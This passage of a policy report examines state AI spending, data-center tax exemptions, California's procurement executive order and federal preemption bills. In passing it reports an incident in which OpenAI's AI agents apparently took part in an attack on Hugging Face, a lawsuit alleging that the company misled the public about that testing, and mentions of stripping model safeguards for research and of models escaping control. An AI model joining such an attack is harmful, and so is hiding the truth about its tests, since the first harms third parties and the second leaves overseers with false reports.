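Free training helps students who would otherwise get none. It is also marketing, because a student who learns on one company's product is more likely to ask for it at work. The state's bargaining position weakens when the free period ends and a whole college system relies on the product. California's universities seem to have noticed this. KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the University of California announced another deal in November 2026 to give students ChatGPT, while the state's higher education systems were considering their own data centers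 and in-house alternatives to commercial products. The community colleges have asked the state for $21 million next year for a more independent network, which they say would cost a "fraction" of commercial services. That is about $10 for each of their roughly two million students, so the claim is plausible, but the state would have to keep paying to maintain the network.

Most of these programs teach people to use AI. Very few teach people to test it, a skill that takes years of study in machine learning or security, so a state could count thousands of certificates and still have nobody who can find a hidden fault in a model.

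### Tax breaks for data centers

A company that buys servers for a data center would normally owe sales tax on them in many states. Between 37 and 40 states, depending on the count, waive some or all of that tax. At Texas's 6.25 percent state rate, the tax on $1 billion of servers would be $62.5 million, and an exempt company saves that amount again each time it replaces them.

A grant program ends when its budget runs out, but a tax exemption has no such limit, because every company that qualifies gets it, however much it buys. Legislators wrote many of these laws, including Washington State's in 2010, before the AI boom, when companies began buying far more equipment at far higher prices.

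Bloomberg Government reported that Virginia's exemption cost $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, about 16 times initial annual projections. According to AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, Texas expected in 2023 to waive about $130 million in 2025, but two years later raised that estimate to more than $1 billion. Georgia made the biggest revision in dollars. AutoInformed reported that Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that wants states to end these tax breaks, found Georgia had raised its fiscal 2026 estimate by 664 percent to $2.5 billion. That implies an earlier estimate of about $330 million. The state expects to lose nearly $3 billion in fiscal 2027.

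There is no reliable national total, but published figures imply that states lose at least $5.8 billion a year. Georgia, Virginia and Texas together lose about $5.1 billion. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research group that focuses on low-income households, counts ten states that each lose more than $100 million, so the other seven add at least $700 million. The true total is higher because 14 states, including Indiana, North Carolina and Utah, disclose nothing, according to News From The States. Illinois stopped publishing its yearly loss in fiscal 2023, after the number of exempt projects had begun to climb, Fortune (2026) reported.

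#### Whether the lost revenue is a subsidy

The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that these figures are misleading, because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax. The principle is sound, since a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, and taxing the machines too would tax the same product twice. But many states don't tax cloud services, so when they exempt the servers, they collect no sales tax at either stage. Most states also tie their data-center exemptions to local economic growth, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). They would have no reason to ask for jobs or investment in return if they were simply applying their normal tax rules.

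The other defense is that the state could never have collected the money. In Urban Milwaukee, Kertscher quoted Ross Milton, an economist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who thinks Wisconsin's new data centers quite likely would not be there without the incentives. If Milton is right, Wisconsin lost much less than its official estimate. The argument is weaker for the states as a group, because companies have to build somewhere. If all the states dropped their exemptions together, most of the data centers would still go up and the states would collect the tax. The argument is also weaker where companies have other reasons to build. Critics in Texas say the industry comes for cheap land and electricity.

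States that do set conditions don't always check whether recipients meet them. Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing* that Texas had audited 20 of the 138 data centers that qualified for the tax break, and that six of the 20 were out of compliance. At the same rate, about 35 of the unaudited centers would also be out of compliance. Auditors may have started with the suspicious cases, so that estimate could be too high.

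#### Tighter terms

Legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict tax breaks for data centers. Eight states passed one, but only Maine ended its breaks completely. Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium on the state's exemption. Washington Governor Bob Ferguson wants to end his state's last exemption for new data centers, which would raise more than $25 million a year, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. Washington had already ended its exemption on replacement servers, which Ferguson's office valued at $60 million a year.

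The dispute was most serious in Virginia, where it led the legislature to end its regular session without a budget. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the compromise in June created the first state tax on data centers' electricity use and kept the sales tax exemption. Governor Abigail Spanberger said the compromise made data centers "pay their fair share" while protecting an industry she considers critical to the state's economy (Washington Examiner, *Spanberger draws a hard line on data center bans*, 2026).

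On September 18 Spanberger followed with an executive order that she called the nation's toughest plan to hold data centers accountable (Calabrese 2026, *Virginia introduces new AI data center regulations*). It limits some state help for projects that use a lot of power and prepares legislation for 2027. Its most useful provision for tracking public money bars state agencies from signing new nondisclosure agreements that would hide a project's public incentives, its demand for resources or its effects on the community. All Virginia News' *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026) notes that the ban doesn't bind local governments, which often negotiate with developers directly. The order also leaves in place the sales tax exemption, which only the legislature can repeal.

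New York has gone further in restricting the industry's data centers while paying for its own. According to *Governors take major actions on AI* (Teale, 2026), Governor Hochul signed a one-year moratorium in July on hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that run AI and cloud services.

### The sums by purpose

The table mixes money that states have spent, money they have promised and tax they have not collected, so the last column matters as much as the amounts.

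| Purpose | Program | Public money | Period and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Empire AI, New York | Up to $340 million | State capital over several years, out of more than $500 million in all |
| Research | Shared AI computing, Massachusetts | $31 million | Grant announced in 2025 |
| Research | CalCompute, California | None | No appropriation; volunteers' report expected by January 1, 2027 |
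| Research and teaching | Community college AI network, California | $21 million | Requested for next year |
| Industry growth | Data-center exemptions, Georgia | $2.5 billion | Estimate for fiscal 2026 alone |
| Industry growth | Data-center exemptions, Virginia | $1.6 billion | Fiscal 2025 alone |
| Industry growth | Data-center exemptions, Texas | More than $1 billion | Fiscal 2025 alone |
| Industry growth | AI tax credits, New Jersey | Up to $500 million | Total under a 2024 law |
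| Industry growth | AI hub, New Jersey | Up to $25 million | Committed in 2025 |
| Safety work | Binghamton center, New York | $25 million from SUNY | Alongside $30 million in gifts; also pays for other research |
| Safety work | Safety projects on Empire AI | Unpublished | Part of the Empire AI total |
| Safety work | Surcharge for testing, California | No figure | Proposed in November 2026 |

Georgia's tax exemption for data centers costs the state as much every 50 days as New York's total commitment to Empire AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because many exempt data centers run ordinary websites and business software, and some would not exist without the tax break. But even if nine-tenths of Georgia's loss were excluded for these reasons, the remaining $250 million a year would be ten times the total SUNY has put into the Binghamton center.

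### Whether the money reaches safety work

Supporters of public computing can fairly say that safety research depends on it. Stripping the safeguards from a large open-weight model and running it thousands of times takes more computing power than a laptop has. The students who learn to do this on Empire AI's machines are also the people states will later need as examiners. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of the money is "for safety" because the same chips and skills serve both safety research and other work.

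METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently investigated an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which OpenAI's AI agents had taken part in an attack. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The investigation relied on a model from the same family as the one in the attack. A nonprofit that had to pay for the computing might not have investigated, and one that depends on the company's gift is in an awkward position if it finds something damaging.

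METR could not have moved its work to a public machine in Buffalo, because OpenAI's leading models run only where OpenAI allows. To study such models independently, a state would need a fund to buy access to them. Such a fund would be small compared with the amounts in the table, since $5 million would pay for a dozen investigations the size of METR's. Public hardware helps most with open-weight models and with research on testing methods.

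Critics can also point out that Empire AI reserves no place for safety research. Its public description emphasizes medicine, climate and new businesses, and researchers in those fields make up most of the demand for AI computing at any university. Their work is valuable, but improving cancer scans, for example, doesn't help the state evaluate frontier models. Some of the research will make AI more capable without making it safer. Students trained in these programs can also leave for AI companies, as those at the Binghamton center probably will.

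The critics have the stronger argument for now, because computing and skills are necessary for safety work but not sufficient. New York could change that without giving up much. A tenth of Beta is about 29 chips, enough to run four copies of a trillion-parameter model all year. If Empire AI guaranteed that much to people testing AI systems, the claim that public computing supports safety would rest on a specific commitment, and nine-tenths of the machine would still be available to everyone else.

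### What states would have to publish

Empire AI could settle most of the question about research by publishing a yearly list of projects with the institution, subject and chip-hours used for each. Beta has about 2.5 million chip-hours a year. If safety projects used 5 percent of them, that would equal 14 chips running around the clock, enough for a substantial program. Half a percent would equal one or two chips. The list should also include the projects Empire AI turned down and how long the accepted ones waited, because a low share for safety could mean either that few people applied or that safety projects kept losing their place in the queue.

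Such a list is only useful if its definition of safety excludes projects that merely mention the word. A workable test is whether a project's results would help someone find, measure or reduce harm that an AI system could cause. Two reviewers from outside the member institutions could apply this test to each project's summary without knowing who wrote it, and publish how often they disagreed.

For data centers, states would need to report each company's tax savings every year, alongside the jobs and investment it promised and the results of any audit. Kasia Tarczynska, who wrote the Good Jobs First report, says states can't have an honest debate while billions in lost revenue stay hidden. That is true whichever side is right about subsidies, since disclosure would also let defenders of the exemptions show what states got for them. The obvious place to start would be the 14 states that don't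 disclose their losses.

Evaluating training deals and hubs requires seeing the contracts, including the terms on what the company gives, what it will charge after the free period, and what it may do with students' data. In each case the state or its partner already has the records.

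## Using state purchasing to set AI safety conditions

States also buy AI, and they can refuse to buy from companies that won't accept their terms. California has made the most ambitious attempt to use this power for safety, in an executive order that Governor Newsom signed on March 30, 2026. Eight months later, state workers can use Claude and ChatGPT at a discount, but the state has apparently not published the safety certifications that the order asked officials to design.

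### How a purchase carries conditions

An agency that wants software publishes a solicitation listing what it needs and what bidders must disclose. The winning bidder signs a contract that includes the state's general terms. If the company breaks those terms, the agency can demand a repair, withhold payment or cancel the contract. In serious cases, the state can bar the company from future bids.

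California uses its purchasing rules to set some conditions on generative AI. The California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) requires bidders to tell the state in writing if they plan to supply generative AI or use it to do the work. The department also added language on generative AI to the state's standard contract terms. The disclosure ensures that an agency knows it is buying AI, but it doesn't ensure the AI's quality.

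### Executive Order N-5-26

The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days, until July 28, to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell to the state. A company would "attest to and explain" its safeguards against:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent;
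- harmful bias, or a lack of controls to reduce it;
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting, and protection from unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance.

The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention the severe risks that California's frontier law addresses, such as help with biological weapons or models that escape human control. The wording is also loose. The certifications "may be incorporated" into contracting, and a company would describe its own policies without the state having to test them, so a company whose staff ignored a good policy could sign truthfully. A stronger condition would let the state test a benefits chatbot before paying for it, to check whether applicants who differ only in name or ethnicity get the same answers. A signed statement still has some value, because a company that lies to win public money could be sued under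 California's False Claims Act.

The order also asked the Government Operations Agency to recommend ways to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

Another clause lets California disagree with the federal government about which suppliers are safe. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, making it the first American company to receive that label, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). Newsom's order requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation. If the officer finds it improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that agencies can easily keep buying from the company.

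The clause may not have mattered yet. It covers only "new" designations, which read literally excludes the Pentagon's, and a federal judge had blocked that designation by early April. Constantin (2026) reported in *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* that California signed its agreement with Anthropic in June despite the federal label.

| What the order asked for | Public result by December 5, 2026 |
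|---|---|
| Recommendations for vendor certifications | Apparently unpublished |
| Recommendations for barring companies after court rulings | Apparently unpublished |
| Guidance on watermarking AI images and video | Apparently unpublished |
| Staff access to vetted AI tools | Claude agreement in June, ChatGPT agreement in December |
| A toolkit for collecting less personal data | Toolkit online, including advice on vendor contracts |

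*California's latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (California Governor's Office, 2026), published two weeks after the deadline, described the Claude agreement and the agencies using it but did not mention certifications. Newsom's September order on AI oversight mentions N-5-26 but reports no results from it. The departments may have sent the governor their recommendations privately, which is all that N-5-26 required.

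CalData's *Data minimization and privacy toolkit* is probably the most useful safeguard so far. It helps departments find and delete data they don't need, which limits what any AI supplier could leak or misuse.

### What a state learns by using AI

An agency that uses AI every day learns things that a company's documents leave out, such as which tasks the tool does badly and how often staff have to correct it. Minnesota linguists use ChatGPT to draft translations and then check them, which cut work that took weeks to under 48 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (2026). The figure comes from OpenAI and doesn't include an error rate, but the linguists' corrections could supply one. If Minnesota recorded them by language, it might learn that Somali drafts need far more repair than Spanish ones and could address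 that in its next contract.

Pennsylvania ran a more systematic trial. For about a year, 175 employees from 14 agencies used ChatGPT, and the state reported in 2025 that they saved an average of 95 minutes on each day they used it, about a fifth of a working day. But the employees estimated the savings themselves, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an AI evaluator, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. A state could get better evidence by giving the tool to a random half of the employees who ask for it and comparing how much work each half finishes and how accurate it is.

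States also need to know which AI systems they already have. A 2023 Connecticut law requires a yearly public inventory of the AI that state agencies use. Before an agency deploys a new system, it must assess whether the system could discriminate unlawfully. California's legislature told the state's technology department to list the state's high-risk automated systems. CalMatters reported in 2025 that the department had found none, although the prison system uses software to score how likely people are to reoffend.

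Using AI can directly improve a state's safety capacity. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (California Governor's Office, 2026) reports that California's technology department and Office of Emergency Services are using Claude to find and patch weaknesses in state code. Staff who do this will learn a lot about what such models can do to a computer system. The Office of Emergency Services also receives frontier developers' reports of critical safety incidents under Senate Bill 53, so some of the people who read those reports could compare them with their own experience. They could also come to depend on Anthropic, which develops Claude and is one of the companies that file the reports.

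The state becomes a promoter when it announces the tool as a success before measuring anything. The June release introduced Claude with praise from Newsom and an Anthropic executive, and highlighted the company's California roots. It offered agencies half-price seats, free training and technical help from Anthropic's developers, but listed no new safety commitment from the company. Chris Given, who directs the technology department, said the state was using its purchasing power to obtain tools "fast and for the best price." That is a reasonable goal for a buyer, but Newsom had described a different use of the state's leverage in March, when the California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* promised that companies would have to meet strong standards.

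### How much leverage California has

ChatGPT licenses for government normally cost $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. If all of California's roughly 250,000 state employees had one at full price, the state would pay $45 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic each have annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, so that would be a small fraction of one percent of either company's revenue. Heavy use and purchases by cities and counties could multiply the figure several times without making California an essential customer.

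The discounts also suggest that California has gained little from its size. Under the December 4 agreement with OpenAI, agencies pay no license fee and half the normal price for usage, with no minimum purchase. OpenAI had already offered the same terms to every state, local and tribal government in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*). Anthropic offers US governments 40 percent off and gave California 50 percent. If both discounts apply to the same list price, California pays about a sixth less than other governments.

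A much larger buyer than California has already failed to change a developer's policy by threatening its business. According to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), an opinion piece by the legal consultant Cat Casey, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a risk after the company refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses. The dispute went to court. Although the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on AI and California wants more, a company that refused the Pentagon on principle would probably also refuse California over an expensive change.

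California does have an advantage because it can switch suppliers. Two competing developers now sell to its agencies at similar discounts, and each would like state workers to get used to its product. A company might accept an inconvenient condition rather than lose that chance, especially if its competitor had already accepted it.

Whether a condition helps people outside state government depends on what it covers. The Government Contractor (2026), a newsletter on procurement law, argues that California's terms will probably affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. This is plausible for a rule about illegal images, because a developer has little reason to keep a laxer policy for everyone else. It is less plausible for rules about data storage or features, because a company can change these for one customer. For example, California's assistant Poppy, which state workers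 developed with help from Claude, has ready-made queries for common government tasks, but these don't change how Claude works for other people.

A company will readily accept a condition it already meets, but that changes nothing. It would refuse to retrain its main model for a $45 million customer. Purchasing is most useful for conditions that cost the company little and give the state something it can't easily get otherwise. For example, a contract could allow the state's scientists to attack the product's safeguards without losing their accounts. New York's testing center has no legal right to that permission, but the state could ask for it in its next software contract.

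### Whether anyone checks

The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* has each agency rate the risk of its own planned use before buying a tool through the statewide AI contracts. If the agency rates the use as low-risk, it fills in a form, keeps it for any future audit and goes ahead with the purchase. It is told not to send the form to the department. The department reviews uses rated moderate or high, and an agency must consult it about any high-risk use. Cities and counties can buy through the same contracts, but the state only encourages them to assess risks.

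It makes sense not to have experts review every agency that wants to use AI for meeting notes. But an agency that underrates the risk of a use avoids the review that would have caught the mistake, and a state whose inventory found no high-risk systems should expect some underrating. These checks also would not reveal whether a supplier keeps its promises, because they examine the agency's plans.

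Outside auditors can find problems that agencies miss, but they take time. According to *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026), New York's state comptroller reported in August 2026 that New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how its government should use AI. A city can replace most of its AI tools in the three years between the recommendations and the report.

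California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company's test agents caused it and that OpenAI had misled the public about its testing. The ChatGPT agreement followed within weeks. That is defensible, since the attorney general is a separately elected official and the state hasn't proved its case. Even a victory might not affect the contract, because the rule that N-5-26 proposed would apply to companies that a court had found to have undermined privacy or civil liberties, and misleading people about safety tests does neither.

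### Regulation by another name

The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026), warned that the certifications could become "de facto regulatory obligations" for companies that want public contracts. Newsom's order supports that reading, since it describes procurement as a tool to "shape market behavior." Casey approves of the method because it is faster than legislation and companies can't soften it in committee. People who distrust the governor's aims will object to bypassing the legislature, because hearings and votes are how the public gets a say in rules. Small companies may also find it harder than OpenAI does to document their policies for each state that asks.

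Other lawyers thought the order did much less. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls it "legally modest in its ambition" because it asks only for recommendations. DLA Piper (2026) likewise describes the order as directions to state agencies, and Akin Gump adds that it has no force of law and doesn't require agencies to re-examine existing contracts. Casey predicted that the new standards would start controlling access to California's market on July 28, but apparently they did not.

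Federal experience also undermines the claim that companies can't lobby against purchasing rules. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, took public comments on an AI clause for its contracts. The version that took effect on October 19 included changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). California could take public comments too, which would answer part of the complaint about bypassing the public.

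These replies describe a weak order, and a stronger one would need a better defense. The best defense is that every customer sets terms, and a company can decline the sale without paying a fine. This works well for conditions on what the state receives, such as a chatbot that treats applicants equally. It works less well if the state refuses a safe product because it dislikes how the company treats its other customers, since the state is then using its budget to govern dealings it has no part in. The certifications would do some of both, because they cover a company's policies in general. Some purchasing conditions are therefore a form of regulation, though purchasing as a whole is not, and a governor who wants those conditions should have to defend them as regulation. Federal law may also treat the two kinds of condition differently.

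### Evidence that purchasing works

California could start by publishing the certifications, the companies that signed them and any that refused. If every bidder signed within a week and changed nothing, the certifications would be a formality. It would be a better sign if a company changed a safeguard for all its customers and cited the state's condition as the reason. A company losing a sale over the certification would also be a good sign, because it would show that the state was willing to do without a product it wanted.

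The state auditor could test the agencies' risk ratings cheaply by picking 300 of the low-risk forms at random and having specialists rate the same uses without seeing the agencies' answers. If the specialists found no high-risk uses, the true share of high-risk uses among the low-risk forms would probably be below 1 percent. If they found 30, the technology department would have good reason to collect the forms.

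Someone has to test whether AI products do what their suppliers promised. A state could keep a few hundred realistic requests from its own agencies, including some that the tool should refuse, and run them before purchase and after every major update. The contract would set the pass mark and let the state suspend payment until a failing product was fixed. If a product failed, was fixed and then passed, that would be good evidence that the state's spending had made it somewhat safer.

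## What federal preemption would reach

Nearly every federal attempt to override state AI law has aimed at duties states impose on AI companies. Most state programs impose no such duties except on companies that seek something from the state, so they would largely survive even the leading House bill on AI. The main exceptions are programs that depend on federal money or on documents that states require from developers.

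### Federal attempts since 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Hung (2026) identifies the provision as section 43201(c) of the original One Big Beautiful Bill Act. States could have kept their laws but could not have enforced most of those that restricted AI. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that a moratorium pauses state authority without requiring a federal standard in its place. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In September 2025 a House Republican proposed another temporary moratorium, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025).

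On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose their non-deployment funds from the BEAD broadband program, the money left over after a state has paid for building networks. The order also told other federal agencies to consider making their grants conditional on states either not passing such laws or promising not to enforce them.

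The order exempts three areas from the legislation that Trump's advisers were to recommend to Congress: child safety, computing and data-center infrastructure, and a state's own purchasing and use of AI. The exemptions apply only to that legislation, so they don't limit the task force or the conditions on federal money.

Much of the order depends on the Commerce Department's list, which was due by March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted that the department still hadn't published it that spring. Without the list, no state is ineligible for the broadband money, and the 90 days the order gives the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a federal reporting standard for AI don't start until the list is published.

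The task force's best-known target was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination," meaning unfair treatment of protected groups by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the federal government soon joined the suit. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. There was no federal AI statute on which to base a preemption claim.

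On May 14, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based on notifying people. EPIC, the civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but efforts to amend the law were already under way.

On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement about state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) argues that a company would deceive consumers by obeying such a law, and that federal law against deceptive business practices therefore preempts the state law. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that under the proposal, obeying a state law is no defense against the FTC.

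The statement would explain to companies how the FTC reads the law, but it would not bind a court. In 2009 the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its drug-labeling rules preempted state lawsuits. The FTC would have to show a judge that a particular state law forces a company to deceive someone. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists the scope of this kind of preemption as a question the proposal leaves open.

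### The House bills

Congress can preempt more state law than the president or the FTC can. In March 2026 the White House sent it the framework that asked for a light national standard. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* asked where that line falls. Retraining a released model, for example, happens after one release but before the next.

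In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, defines the reach of preemption by subject. Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

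- what developers must disclose about catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification, including any duty to give auditors access to a model, its weights, its training data or its test results;
- reports to governments about safety incidents.

Under the bill's four savings clauses, states could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchasing and use of AI.

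Courts could read the word "new" in two ways. It might mean obligations that a state creates after the bill passes, which would leave the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois in force, or it might mean obligations beyond the federal ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office states that the clause is aimed at those three states' laws, but a judge would start from the bill's text and could give the summary little weight.

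Preemption would also cover more developers than the federal duties that replace state ones. The bill regulates developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. Section 9's preemption applies to anyone who builds an AI model. A company that trained a dangerous model with less computing power would have no federal duties under the bill, and states could not require it to report incidents or submit to audits. This gap will grow if training becomes more efficient. The June draft's preemption expired after three years, so Congress would have had to revisit the question, but section 9 has no expiry date.

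The clause doesn't mention shutdown orders. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and it restricts federal officials, but not state officials, to this process. California could argue that the emergency shutoff in Newsom's November proposals falls outside all three areas. A developer would probably reply that a state order obstructs the federal process, which has its own hearings and time limits.

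Sponsors say the bill would set uniform standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the June draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption would be an excellent first step. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July version gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

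Trahan's November 19 proposal to change the bill to "floor preemption" would remove most of the bill's problems for states that want stricter rules.

| Measure | What it does to state AI law | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Would have paused enforcement for ten years | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive Order 14365 | Directs lawsuits, funding conditions and agency action | In force, but the task force has won no ruling against a state AI law |
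| White House framework | Asks Congress for a light national standard | A recommendation |
| FTC statement | Argues that federal law overrides some state laws on AI outputs | A proposal; the comment period ended July 31 |
| June House draft | Would preempt laws on model development for three years | Never introduced in that form; FRONTIER Act carries on its frontier provisions |
| FRONTIER Act | Would preempt new obligations on developers in three areas | In committee |
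| Floor version | Would preempt only weaker state laws | Trahan's proposal |

H.R. 9925 went to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats take control of the House that month, so a new version is more likely to set a floor. It would still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump's order calls for a "minimally burdensome" standard. Because Trump wants a ceiling rather than a floor, there may well be no new law. New York's reporting duties will almost certainly take effect on January 1 without a federal statute to stop them.

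### When a state acts as a customer

Under the market-participant doctrine, courts usually don't treat a state as a regulator when it spends its own money in a market, as a private company does when it buys cement or hires builders. The doctrine began with cases about the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate trade. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court let South Dakota's state-owned cement plant serve state residents first during a shortage, although a law ordering private plants to do so would have been unconstitutional.

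Courts apply similar reasoning to preemption, as two cases about federal labor law show. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred the state from buying from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years. The law punished companies for how they treated their workers, whether or not this affected what the state bought. In 1993 the Court let a Massachusetts agency require every contractor on the Boston Harbor cleanup to accept a labor agreement, which a private owner might also have wanted in order to prevent strikes and finish on time.

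A judge therefore asks whether the condition serves the state's interest in what it is buying. A requirement that a benefits chatbot give applicants equal treatment easily passes that test, and so does the state's right to attack the chatbot's safeguards before paying for it. Newsom's proposal to bar companies from state contracts if a court has found that they undermined privacy or civil liberties looks much more like Wisconsin's law, because it would penalize past conduct toward other people.

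That proposal isn't illegal today. Wisconsin lost because Congress had already put a federal agency in charge of labor disputes, and Congress has not set up a similar arrangement for AI. The FRONTIER Act would also include a savings clause that expressly protects state purchasing, so California would not need to rely on the doctrine alone. The clause would help less if a state used contracts to demand audits of a company's whole research program. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that a savings clause doesn't prevent a court from finding that a state law conflicts with a federal one.

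State grants get less protection from preemption than purchases when their conditions reach beyond the project the state is paying for. In 2008 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that barred employers from using state grants to influence union organizing. New Jersey's AI tax credits don't raise the issue, because they require investment and jobs but no safety measures. If New Jersey required recipients to accept audits of catastrophic risk, a developer could argue that the state was using the credits to regulate.

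Courts developed the doctrine partly to work out what Congress meant, so Congress could explicitly restrict state purchasing, though none of the current federal proposals does.

### Program by program

The table covers the direct effect on each program. Under the executive order, any state could also lose broadband money because of its other AI laws.

| Program | 2025 moratorium | Executive order | White House framework | FTC statement | House bills |
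|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Probably exempt | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leave alone, with some doubt about reporting terms |
| AI policy office | Leaves alone, but pauses rules it enforces | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leave alone; would strip New York's office of most duties to oversee |
| Testing center | Leaves alone, but stops enforced company filings | Could cut federal research grants | Would probably end state-required filings | Leaves alone | Override state-required filings; FRONTIER Act also bars required access |
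| Public computing | Leaves alone | Could cut federal grants | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leave alone; California's proposed surcharge at risk |
| Grants and tax breaks | Leaves alone | Could cut federal grants that help pay for them | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leave alone unless they impose developer duties |
| Purchasing | Unclear | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Could affect conditions on bias | FRONTIER Act expressly protects it |

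The moratorium had an exception for laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, which fits sandboxes well. It had no equally clear exception for the conditions states put on their purchases, so California would probably have needed the market-participant doctrine to defend its own.

Sandbox contracts raise a small problem under the FRONTIER Act. The bill counts any company that builds or owns an AI model as a developer, even if the model is only for internal use, and its incident-reporting area covers failures of safety measures. A company in Utah's sandbox that builds its own model might claim that the state can't make it report such failures. The claim should fail, because the company agreed to report in return for legal relief and because the bill lets states regulate how businesses use AI. Adding a sentence to the bill to protect voluntary agreements would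 remove the doubt.

Congress can't abolish a state's AI policy office by preemption. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. But Congress can cancel the duties an office enforces. Utah's office would lose little of its work, since it mainly advises lawmakers and signs contracts. New York's DIGIT would lose most of its work, because developers' frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports all fall within section 9.

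The bills would give state attorneys general something in exchange. Under the FRONTIER Act, an attorney general could opt in to receive audit and verification reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A state could not sue over a violation if the federal government had sued over it first. Only federal officials could demand the unredacted verification reports and their supporting material. Whether New York would be better or worse informed depends on how much the companies redact.

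New York could also keep the attorney general's portal for technology workers. Section 9 covers information that a developer discloses, and a tip from an employee is not a disclosure by the developer.

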